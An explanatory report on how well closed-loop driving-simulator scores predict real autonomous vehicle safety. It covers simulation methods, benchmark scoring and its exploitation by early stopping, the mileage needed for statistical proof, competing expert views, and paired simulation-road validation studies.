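# How well closed-loop simulator scores predicted real autonomous vehicle safety

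## What a simulator score measures and what counts as safety on the road

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions. It steers, accelerates, brakes, monitors the road and responds to what happens there. A person or dispatch service chooses only the destination. The stated conditions are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system may drive. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions most of the industry follows, calls them the operational design domain, shortened here to operating domain.

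Developers test autonomous driving systems in simulators, on closed courses and on public roads. Waymo (2020), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described all three in an account of how it decides whether its cars are ready. By September 2020 its cars had covered more than 20 million miles in automated mode on public roads, but only 74,000 of those miles were driverless, with no human behind the wheel. That driverless record was too short to show much about safety, so the case for removing the safety driver had to rest largely on other evidence, including simulation. A simulator can run the same hazard a thousand times, without risk to anyone, before the software is used on public roads. More than a decade of road testing has left a record for checking whether good simulator results were followed by safe driving. The answer is also relevant to AI agents, which are systems built on a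 language model that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, because their developers also publish benchmark scores before release.

### One cycle of closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the driving software's actions change the simulated world and therefore the software's next inputs. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical cycle. A renderer produces the images that the car's cameras would record from its current position. The driving software takes these images, the car's speed and a route command such as "left", and outputs a planned path. A controller converts the path into a steering angle and an acceleration. A model of the vehicle then calculates the car's position one time step later, and the renderer produces new images from there.

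The vehicle model can be simple. Theirs treats the car as a bicycle with position (x, y), heading θ, speed v and wheelbase L. For a steering angle δ and an acceleration a, the state changes as follows:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v tan δ)/L, dv/dt = a

Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second towards a van parked 30 metres ahead, and the simulator runs ten cycles a second. The software plans a stop, and the controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. One cycle later the car has moved 0.98 metres and slowed to 9.6 metres per second, and the van fills slightly more of the next image. The car needs 12.5 metres to stop at that rate, so it stops well short of the van. If the software had missed the van for the first two seconds, the car would have had only 10 metres left and would have hit it. Errors accumulate because each plan starts from where the previous one left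 the car.

The simulator also has to move the other road users before it produces the next input. In some simulators they repeat a recording, while in others they follow a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle in front, or an adversarial program steers them towards dangerous situations. Some simulators leave out the images and pass the software a list of objects with their positions and sizes. This takes much less computation, but it assumes perfect perception and cannot test a system that maps camera images directly to a path.

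In open-loop evaluation, the software receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, and an evaluator measures the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. Nobody executes the plan, so in the van example the next recorded image would show the view from a car whose driver had already braked, however bad the software's proposal was. Ljungbergh and colleagues also point out that two different paths may be equally good, yet only the one nearer the recording scores well. The data can also be too easy. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Bench2Drive* that about 75% of the frames in the validation set of nuScenes, a popular collection of driving recordings, require only driving straight. A model given only the car's own motion reached errors similar to those of elaborate camera-based systems. Newer open-loop benchmarks such as NAVSIM score a four-second plan for collisions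 and progress instead of its distance from the recording, but the other road users still do not react.

### Hand-built worlds, replayed logs and neural reconstructions

In CARLA, an open-source simulator that many research groups use, artists and programmers built the towns, vehicles and weather by hand, and test designers script the events. A designer can therefore have a pedestrian step out from behind a bus and repeat the event exactly. But Ljungbergh and colleagues note that it is difficult to make the images look real and to make enough different objects to match the variety of real streets.

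In log replay, the simulator puts the car at the start of a recorded real drive and moves all other road users along the paths they actually took. The test is closed-loop for the camera images, which change as the car moves, but not for the other road users, who don't react to it. Their behaviour is therefore realistic only while the car does roughly what the original car did. If it brakes earlier, the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path and may hit it, which a real driver would usually avoid.

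In neural reconstruction, a neural network learns a three-dimensional model of a scene from the recordings of a car that drove through it. It can then render images of the scene from positions where that car never was. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) reconstructs a scene from 10 to 20 seconds of multi-camera recording in about 1.5 seconds, while earlier methods took minutes to hours per clip. It separates the fixed background from the moving vehicles and people, so that a tester can move them independently.

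The method is weakest where the recording has gaps. Once vehicles leave their recorded paths, the simulator has to render camera views that the log does not contain, as Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *RECAST*. *RECAST* generates a complete vehicle from a single recorded view of it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces the reconstruction with a generative video model inside AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator. Both approaches produce plausible images, but there is no recording to check the invented parts against. NeuroNCAP's renderer could handle only rigid objects, so its crash scenarios left out pedestrians, an important omission for safety.

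How a simulator's world looks and how its traffic behaves are separate choices, so a photorealistic simulator may still have traffic that does not react to the car. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several platforms on this point and lists HUGSIM, which uses reconstructed scenes, as offering replayed, rule-following and adversarial traffic.

### The driving score

CARLA's public leaderboard made one kind of score standard. The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, R, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction:

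driving score = R × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. The leaderboard averages the scores of all routes.

The score combines safety with progress, so a car that crashes can score the same as one that doesn't. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that drives without fault for 42% of the route and then stops for good also scores 42, if no other penalty applies.

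Entrants learned to exploit the way the score combines distance and infractions. Suppose a system's infractions multiply its score by an average factor I for every kilometre driven. After a fraction x of a route L kilometres long, its expected score is about 100 × x × I^(xL). This rises at first as the car covers ground, then falls as the penalties multiply, with a peak at x = −1/(L ln I). In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) estimated I at 0.43 for their own model on routes of about 10.3 kilometres, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 kilometres. Without early stopping, the model completed 68.5% of the routes on average and scored 0.96 out of 100. When set to stop after about a kilometre, the same model completed 11.5% and scored about five times as high, at 5.10, although it drove no better.

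CARLA altered the formula in March 2025 for this reason. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* the penalties add up in a denominator instead of multiplying:

driving score = R / (1 + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

Hitting a vehicle now adds 0.70 to the divisor and running a red light adds 0.40, so the first car in the example scores 100/2.1, or about 47.6. Despite its crash, it now ranks above the car that stopped without an infraction, which still scores 42. If infractions come at a steady rate, driving further now always raises the score. The organisers advise against comparing results across the two versions.

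Other benchmarks weigh progress and infractions differently. Bench2Drive shortens the routes to about 150 metres, with one difficult situation in each, and adds a success rate that counts only routes finished without any infraction. The scoring rules can still change a planner's result. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Hydra-NeXt, a planner that scores 65.89 when slow driving counts as an infraction and 73.86 under a protocol that reports speed separately and allows more time. NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge, as described in *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is stricter about crashes. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from its route corridor. Otherwise the score depends only on progress and reaches its maximum when the car covers 80% of the distance in the log.

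Splitting the score into parts does not fully remove the problem. Gao and colleagues tested seven planners on HUGSIM, including an unmodified version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model. Openpilot had the best collision figure of the seven but the worst route completion, about 22%. It often stalled, and a stationary car causes few collisions.

The driving score omits severity and exposure, both of which matter for injuries. The penalty for hitting a vehicle is the same at 5 kilometres an hour as at 50. NeuroNCAP does account for severity, giving 5 points to a run without a collision and 4 × (1 − impact speed/reference speed) to a run with one, where the reference speed is what the impact speed would have been if the car had done nothing. Exposure is how often a hazard occurs per mile of ordinary driving. The long CARLA routes that Zimmerlin and colleagues used pack around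 100 staged situations into roughly 10 kilometres. This makes testing efficient, but a collision rate measured there cannot be converted directly into crashes per million miles in a city.

### Outcomes on the road

Safety on the road has no single measure either. The table lists the outcomes one might check a simulator score against, with rough US figures.

| Outcome | How common | Who reports it |
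|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: the safety driver or the system switches automated driving off | One per several hundred to tens of thousands of test miles | Companies testing in California, to the state, until rules changed in 2026 |
| Contact with a vehicle, person or object | More common than injury crashes; many contacts cause only minor damage | Companies, to federal and state regulators, above certain thresholds |
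| Injury crash | For human drivers, on the order of one per million miles, and more in dense cities | Companies, to regulators; police |
| Death | For human drivers, roughly one per 100 million miles | Police; companies, to regulators |
| Recall | Occasional, but one recall can cover a whole fleet | Companies, to the federal regulator |
| Permit decision | A few per company | State regulators |

Disengagements are attractive as data mainly because they are plentiful. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…*, a campaign group's reading of California's figures for 2025, gives 174 for Waymo over 3.3 million test miles (one per 19,234 miles), 20 for Zoox over 1.2 million (one per 60,682) and 244 for Nuro over about 158,000 (one per 646). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns against comparing companies on such numbers. In 2026 it dropped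 the requirement to report disengagements, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

Crashes are closer to what people care about, but they take far more driving to measure. Companies with California testing permits covered a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). At the rough rates in the table, human drivers would have about nine injury crashes and 0.1 deaths over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers, or even several times more dangerous, would therefore be likely to complete a year of testing without a death.

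Raw crash counts need to be adjusted for miles driven, which the dashboard of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not do, according to the blog Safe Self Drive (2026). The counts also include collisions that someone else caused, whereas the AlpaSim score counts only those for which the simulated car was at fault. Developers often focus on crashes of moderate severity. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* summarises Waymo's analysis of its first 22 million miles, which compared the company's cars with human drivers on crashes that led to a police report, an injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo argued that these crashes are more informative than minor scrapes.

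Recalls and permits are decisions about a system, so neither gives a rate of harm. A recall shows that a company or regulator identified a safety defect, and its date depends partly on how hard someone looked for the defect. A permit reflects what a regulator accepted as evidence. California's DMV issues testing and deployment permits, and since April 2026 its rules have put more weight on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies that run robotaxis must also satisfy the state Public Utilities Commission's separate rules, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. If simulator results helped a company get a permit, the permit is not independent proof that those results were right.

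### Reproducing, ranking and forecasting

People who ask whether a simulator "works" may mean any of three things. They may be asking whether the same software brakes and steers in the simulator as it would in the same situation on the road. A paired test, which measures the software in both settings, can answer that. They may be asking whether the simulator ranks systems correctly, which can be checked only with simulated and road results for several systems. Or they may be asking whether it predicts how often people will be hurt, which can be checked only against crash records over a very large number of miles.

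Success at one does not imply success at the others. Suppose systems A and B each drive 10 million miles in a city, and A has 10 injury crashes while B has 20.

A hand-built simulator full of reckless traffic produces 1,000 injury crashes for A over the same distance and 2,000 for B. It ranks the two correctly and gets the ratio right, but as a forecast of injury crashes it is 100 times too high.

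A second simulator uses reconstructed scenes and matches every recorded drive to within ten centimetres. But all its recordings come from daytime, and most of B's crashes happen after dark. It produces 9 crashes for A and 5 for B, so a buyer who relied on it would choose B, the more dangerous system.

A third simulator predicts 10 crashes for A, the same number that A has on the road. All ten predicted crashes occur at junctions that the real car crosses safely, and the simulator misses all ten real crashes, which involve cyclists in narrow streets. The total is right only because these errors cancel, and they would no longer cancel in a city with fewer junctions and more cyclists.

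## Three views of how much a simulator score proves

Specialists in automated driving disagree about how much a simulator can prove about safety. Some developers hold that a realistic enough simulator can supply most of the proof. Several safety researchers value simulators for finding faults, but want results from the road before they call a car safe. Waymo treats simulation as one of many kinds of evidence in a safety case. All three views have to deal with the fact that road deaths are too rare for a developer to measure their rate before release.

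### Simulation as the main proof

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US policy research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

Suppose a fleet has λ deaths per mile. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn) when λ is tiny. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the human one, n must be so large that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

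e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275-million-mile figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for fleets that have deaths, in which one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 578 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

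The distances are much longer if the developer wants to estimate the rate itself or show a moderate improvement on human drivers. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results in miles, all at 95% confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
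| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large commercial fleet can drive the distances needed for injuries and crashes, but a few hundred test cars would need years for most of them. Even these distances are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the human rate is known and fixed. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many crashes and injuries go unreported.

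Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". They listed simulation, scenario tests, mathematical modelling and pilot studies among the methods that might fill the gap, but warned that uncertainty would remain even with all of them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), written for a general audience, said that an accurate measurement might be impossible "until many, many autonomous vehicles hit the roads". Developers who want simulation to provide most of the evidence for safety often start from Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but they claim more for simulation than Kalra and Paddock did.

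They also argue that software changes long before a fleet can drive that far. The calculation holds only for a system that stays the same and drives in the same conditions. Lorenzo Strigini stated this assumption in a message that Jones (2025) quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. Taken strictly, this assumption means that each new release resets the mile count to zero. Even a fleet that drove five million miles a week would have to leave its software unchanged for 55 weeks to reach 275 million. In a simulator, a developer can test every new release in the same situations before it reaches the road. Waymo does this by running new software against logs of earlier drives, and in 2020 it gave speed and scale as the method's main advantages.

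Simulation also supplies hazards that road tests rarely encounter. When the chipmaker NVIDIA released its Drive Constellation simulator, Axios' *Playing God (virtually) with self-driving vehicles* (2019) explained its appeal by saying that test cars could drive around for decades waiting for the difficult conditions that a simulator can produce on demand.

A simulator may be wrong, but *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) argues that developers can measure how wrong it is. Raquel Urtasun heads Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks. A truck covers at most about 100,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 1,000 testing on real roads would need a year to drive the distance in which human drivers have one fatal crash. Staging such crashes there would be unethical and often impossible.

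Urtasun distinguishes simulators by what a developer can safely conclude from them. An ordinary simulator can catch bugs that a new software version has introduced. A better one can show in which situations the system will fail. Only the most realistic can provide evidence for a safety case. Realism here means that the software drives in the simulator as it would on the road in the same situation, regardless of how convincing the images look to a person.

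Urtasun also argues that matching the overall amount of hard braking is not enough. The software might brake in the simulator because it wrongly detects pedestrians in a crowd, and on a real motorway because it mistakes pieces of tyre for something more dangerous. The totals would match even though the simulator had not reproduced the real fault. Urtasun therefore recommends paired tests on digital copies of real drives, scored by how far the simulated path differs from the real one. Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7% for its own simulator on such tests. By this argument, a developer can replace a large share of road testing with simulated driving if the simulator does as well across a comprehensive range of situations.

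By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost reaching Kalra and Paddock's 2016 figure of 275 million. This does not settle the question, because their figure applies only if no deaths occur in those miles. Waymo's published statistics combine deaths with serious injuries, a category with about three crashes so far, and the company says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful statistic on deaths alone. The comparison is also inexact because the rate of 1.09 covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles and lorries, whereas Waymo's total comes from cars on surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

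Those miles also combine driving by every software and hardware version Waymo has used without a driver. Waymo defends this pooling as normal practice, since studies of automatic emergency braking often pool several manufacturers' systems, and it notes that recent driving makes up most of the total. The pooled data can show whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes. Waymo treats the safety of the next release as a separate question and answers it with tests before deployment.

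The mileage also came too late to inform Waymo's original decision to remove the safety driver. Waymo still relies partly on simulation for evidence about deaths. It cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. In the simulator, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

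### Road outcomes as the only proof

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor, has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black call simulation generally desirable because it costs less per mile than road testing and puts nobody at risk. But they object that even with a perfect simulator, someone still has to decide what to simulate.

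Testers usually give rare hazards more weight than they have on the road, because this exposes faults sooner. But when the situations come from a test plan rather than a large sample of real driving, the plan omits any hazard that nobody thought of, however many miles are simulated. Someone has to meet that hazard on a real road first. Koopman, Kane and Black therefore argue that simulation does not reduce the distance needed to observe rare events. It does let human drivers in ordinary cars do much of the observing.

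Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), explains why collecting more data may not close the gap. Rare events on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that each is so unlikely that it will probably be missing from the data, but there are so many that together they pose a serious risk. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which would probably not include a jackpot.

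The remedy can work slowly. Suppose there are 100,000 different rare hazards, and a car meets each of them once in 10 billion miles. It will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles. A developer that collects 100 million miles of driving will record about 1,000 hazards, nearly all different. Even if it simulates every one and fixes the software, about 99% of the hazards remain untested, and the car still meets one of those about every 101,000 miles.

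Many of these hazards are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not examples that distinguish these two situations. Koopman's team also found that one perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites.

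If a developer runs a set of scenarios, fixes what fails and reruns the set until everything passes, the result shows only that the software is free of the bugs this set can find. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, after the insects that survive a pesticide because it does not affect them. A situation that differs only slightly from one in the set may still cause a crash. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that a developer needs new scenarios to check each round of repairs.

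Simulation is still useful for finding faults. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) recommended fault injection, or deliberately introducing errors into a system, as an efficient way to test unusual cases. Such a test can prove that a fault exists, but not that there are no others.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who became senior safety adviser to NHTSA in late 2021, places more emphasis on software faults. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that automation moves human error from driving to coding, where it can go unnoticed until some situation triggers it. Her remedy is testing in simulation "but predominantly in the real world", because "not every possibility can be modeled".

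Cummings cites a crash in March 2023, when a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Many experts had thought this nearly impossible for a car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). According to Cruise, the software had predicted where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected the lidar data that showed where it really was. A simulator can expose this kind of fault only if its designers include a bus that bends. Cummings also points to phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. Nobody had anticipated it, and drivers reported it in cars from many manufacturers.

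A developer's commercial interest makes these gaps more worrying. The company that wrote the software usually also builds the simulator, picks the scenarios and sets the pass mark. Cummings expects that, without clear standards and regulation, companies will cut corners to reach the market sooner, and concludes that they "should not be left to police themselves".

A robotaxi service also depends on people. Koopman describes today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver. When the software has low confidence, perhaps about the colour of a traffic light, it can request help from a remote assistant. The car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have time to act and make the right decision. A simulator that runs only the driving software leaves out most of this chain. Real driving includes the whole chain and every hazard that designers didn't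 foresee, all in their real proportions.

Under this standard of proof, most of the evidence comes after deployment, and some is now available. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. However, the institute considers federal data too poor for continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet. Koopman expects that the overall effect of robotaxis at scale won't be known for years, and thinks the public will judge them incident by incident until then. Cummings wants regulators to set the boundaries within which the cars may operate in the meantime.

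### Simulation as one part of a safety case

UL 4600, the main industry standard for autonomous vehicle safety, covers how to combine simulator results with other evidence and does not require a simulator score or a number of miles. Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards and testing organisation, produced it with the company Edge Case Research. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that he was its primary author. He is also one of the best-known critics of treating simulator results as proof of safety.

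UL 4600 requires a safety case, in which the developer states its safety goals and argues from evidence that the system meets them. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the standard's definition, which ties the case to a particular use in a particular environment, so an argument about taxis in Phoenix would not cover lorries in Michigan. Under the standard, the developer chooses the design process and test methods.

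Suppose a developer claims that its car can stop for a child who runs out from between parked vehicles. A thousand simulated runs without a collision support the claim only if the real car brakes as hard and detects the child as early as the simulated one, and the runs cover the speeds and distances that occur in the city. The developer needs separate evidence for each of these conditions, which is why Waymo tests hard braking on a closed course.

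Developers aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, since no form of transport is free of risk. To make this testable, a developer sets acceptance criteria, which describe what counts as acceptable, and validation targets, which are the values it must reach to argue that it has met the criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a release.

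| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
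| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road compliance | Obedience to traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users interactions | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often staff discover new ones |
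| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible consequence of each known bug |
| Risk management | Open risks, and whether staff resolve them in time |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service and may require its suspension |

Simulation matters most for two of these. In collision avoidance testing, another road user does something dangerous, such as cutting in or stepping into the road, and Waymo compares its system's response with that of a model driver who is sober and watching the conflict. Each scenario counts for or against the system depending on how well the system avoids the collision and limits injury compared with the model driver. Waymo then scores the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum. For example, a system that crashes in 12 of 100 simulated cut-ins may pass if the model driver crashes in 20, even if the model driver would have avoided three of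 those 12 crashes.

A test of this kind shows how well the system handles a conflict once it has begun, but not how often conflicts occur or how often the system causes one. Predicted collision risk is Waymo's estimate of the overall collision rate. To produce it, staff combine real collisions and near misses with counterfactual simulations, which estimate what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if a safety driver brakes for a cyclist, Waymo can simulate the next few seconds as though the software had stayed in control. It has to model how the cyclist would have reacted, and if the car and cyclist collide in the simulation, it estimates the severity. Waymo then compares the resulting rate per million miles, broken down by severity, with a human benchmark and with earlier releases.

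Waymo said in 2020 that it used both road driving and simulation for this estimate because it did not think either alone could support a confident decision. When a safety driver is on board, the real software controls the real car for nearly the whole trip and only the moments after a takeover need simulating, which makes the result more believable. Re-running old logs with new software covers far more driving.

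The two criteria also might not reveal a security hole or a failing brake component. A car could keep its collision rate low by stopping whenever it was unsure, much as openpilot did on HUGSIM, so Waymo measures stops and strandings separately. Rare, severe crashes barely change an average rate, so they have their own criterion. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. Senior staff weigh the twelve results together, and no criterion automatically overrides the rest, although single events have blocked entire deployments. The paper does not publish the targets. It calls for industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure, and then on minimum benchmarks.

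The specialists responsible for each method report on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders reviews their reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board also decides how the release enters service, and can exclude conditions such as dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap total mileage and divide the permitted miles between cities.

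These limits reduce the harm if the prediction was wrong. Suppose Waymo expected one injury crash per million miles and the true rate was five. With a cap of two million miles, the fleet would have about ten such crashes instead of the expected two. That difference is too large to put down to chance, and Waymo could withdraw the release before it drove any further. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the same sequence, in which the criteria produce a prediction and data from the road later confirm or contradict it. On this account, a good crash record checks the approval process but does not replace the safety case for the next release.

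Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases have their own weakness, which is that a company arguing that its product is safe will tend to collect evidence in favour. To counter this, Waymo publishes its approach, has people other than the owners of the test methods write the safety case, and has a further reviewer look for bias, though all of these people work for Waymo.

### Facts that could decide between them

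Records can settle much of this disagreement. Urtasun's argument depends on how closely simulator and real-world results agree in paired tests, especially in emergencies, which developers can rarely stage. A developer that uses scores to choose between systems also needs to know whether the system with the better score drives better.

The most direct check on Waymo's approach is to compare its simulated crash estimates with the crashes that followed. Disengagements in real driving might give an earlier warning, if companies or software versions with fewer disengagements also had fewer crashes.

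Koopman and Cummings would have the stronger case if the worst failures involved situations that no one had simulated. If developers had simulated those situations and misjudged or ignored the results, the fault would lie more with them than with the simulator. Because companies write their own safety cases, it also matters what regulators accepted as proof and how often they later had to reverse their decisions.

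## Whether a simulated drive matches the same drive on the road

Paired tests have found that simulated and real drives agree closely in ordinary driving, as Urtasun's argument requires. Engineers who staged emergencies on closed tracks found larger differences, especially in how hard the car braked and how close it came to a pedestrian.

### Junctions and curves in a neural simulator

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them at NVIDIA, used paired tests in *Sim2Val* to reduce how much road driving a developer needs. They selected 138 events at intersections and 75 on curves from recorded road tests of an end-to-end driving system, in which a neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. They rebuilt each event in a neural reconstruction simulator. Each simulated run replayed the first 2 seconds of the recording, and then the same software drove in closed loop for 8 seconds.

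The comparison for each event used two measurements, taken both on the road and in the simulator: the distance to the nearest other vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated and real values lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Both measurements had correlations above 0.9, and the correlation for distance to the nearest vehicle reached 0.995 at intersections.

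The team ran another 781 intersections and 423 curves in the simulator alone. They combined these with the pairs using control variates, a statistical method that corrects for chance in a small sample of hard-to-collect measurements by using easier ones.

Suppose a car drives through 100 junctions and keeps an average of 10 metres from the nearest vehicle. Those junctions may happen to be quieter than most. To check, the developer replays the same 100 junctions in the simulator, which gives an average of 11 metres, and simulates 800 others, which give 9 metres. The 100 junctions were therefore roomier than usual by 2 simulated metres, and the developer lowers the road average to allow for this:

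estimate = road average − β × (simulated average for the pairs − simulated average for the other events)

With β = 0.8, the estimate is 10 − 0.8 × (11 − 9) = 8.4 metres. The best value of β is the slope of the line fitted to predict road results from simulated ones, multiplied by k/(k + n), where n is the number of pairs and k is the number of simulator-only events. This factor shrinks the correction when k is small, because the average over the simulator-only events is then uncertain too.

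A constant error in the simulator doesn't affect the estimate. If the simulator overstated every distance by 5 metres, both simulated averages would rise by 5 and the estimate would still be 8.4. If the simulated results had nothing to do with the real ones, β would be close to zero and the road average would stay as it was. A bad simulator therefore wastes computing time but doesn't distort the estimate, as long as the extra events come from the same mix of driving as the pairs. If the 800 other junctions were all in narrow streets, the correction would be wrong. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often break this condition by collecting mainly interesting or dangerous events.

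The saving depends on the correlation ρ. If Var(F) is the variance of the road measurement from one event to the next, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

The first part of the formula is the variance from road data alone, and the second is the share of that variance that remains after the correction. With n = 138 pairs and k = 781 extra simulations, k/(k + n) is 0.85. The table applies the formula to several correlations.

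| Correlation | Cut in variance | Road events that 138 pairs could replace | The same with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 84.1% | 870 | about 13,800 |
| 0.9 | 68.8% | 443 | 726 |
| 0.43 | 15.7% | 164 | 169 |
| 0.07 | 0.4% | 139 | 139 |

At intersections, the team measured an 82.9% cut in variance, slightly below the formula's 84.1%. With that cut, 138 road events combined with simulation gave as precise an estimate as 807 road events alone. For the distance to the nearest vehicle on curves, the cut was 69.5%. The correction also changed the estimates themselves, lowering the average distance at intersections from 10.56 to 9.59 and raising it on curves from 10.77 to 11.94.

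At a correlation of 0.43, the same 138 events would be equivalent to only 164, and even unlimited simulation could not raise this above 169. The 0.43 comes from another experiment in the paper, which compared open-loop with closed-loop simulation on the nuPlan driving benchmark and involved no road tests. It is the correlation for how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections. The correlation was 0.79 for how far the car strayed from a reference path near long vehicles. The measure more closely related to danger was therefore harder to predict, although the two measures came from different kinds of scene.

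The same paper tested a four-legged robot whose simulator predicted real performance poorly. The team commanded the robot to move at 200 different velocities, measured how closely it followed each one over two seconds, and repeated the tests in a simulator. The robot's controller had learned to walk in simulation, yet the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations cut the variance of the estimate by only about 0.3%. The team then trained a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded velocity. Training it on 50 of the pairs of real and simulated tests raised the correlation to 0.62. But those pairs could not also count towards the estimate, so its variance was only about 6% lower than with the 200 real tests alone.

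### What a high correlation can hide

Even a correlation of 0.995 allows errors that matter for safety. The distance to the nearest vehicle varied widely between intersections, with an average of 10.6 and a standard deviation of about 12. A simulator that puts the other cars in the right places will reproduce most of that variation, whatever the driving software does. Even after the best straight-line correction, the simulated distance would typically be wrong by about 1.2 metres, if the distances are in metres. An error of that size hardly matters at an empty junction, but it could be the difference between missing a cyclist and hitting one.

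The runs were also short. Both drives began with the same 2 seconds, which left only 8 seconds for small differences to build up. And the team compared averages, whereas safety depends on rare bad events. If a developer used the same method for crashes, scoring 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the 138 road events would probably include no crashes. Every road score would then be 0, as would the covariance between the road and simulated scores. That would make β 0, so the simulated scores would not affect the result, however many crashes the simulator predicted. Luo and colleagues say their method covers only one element of validation, and rare extremes and known failures need separate tests.

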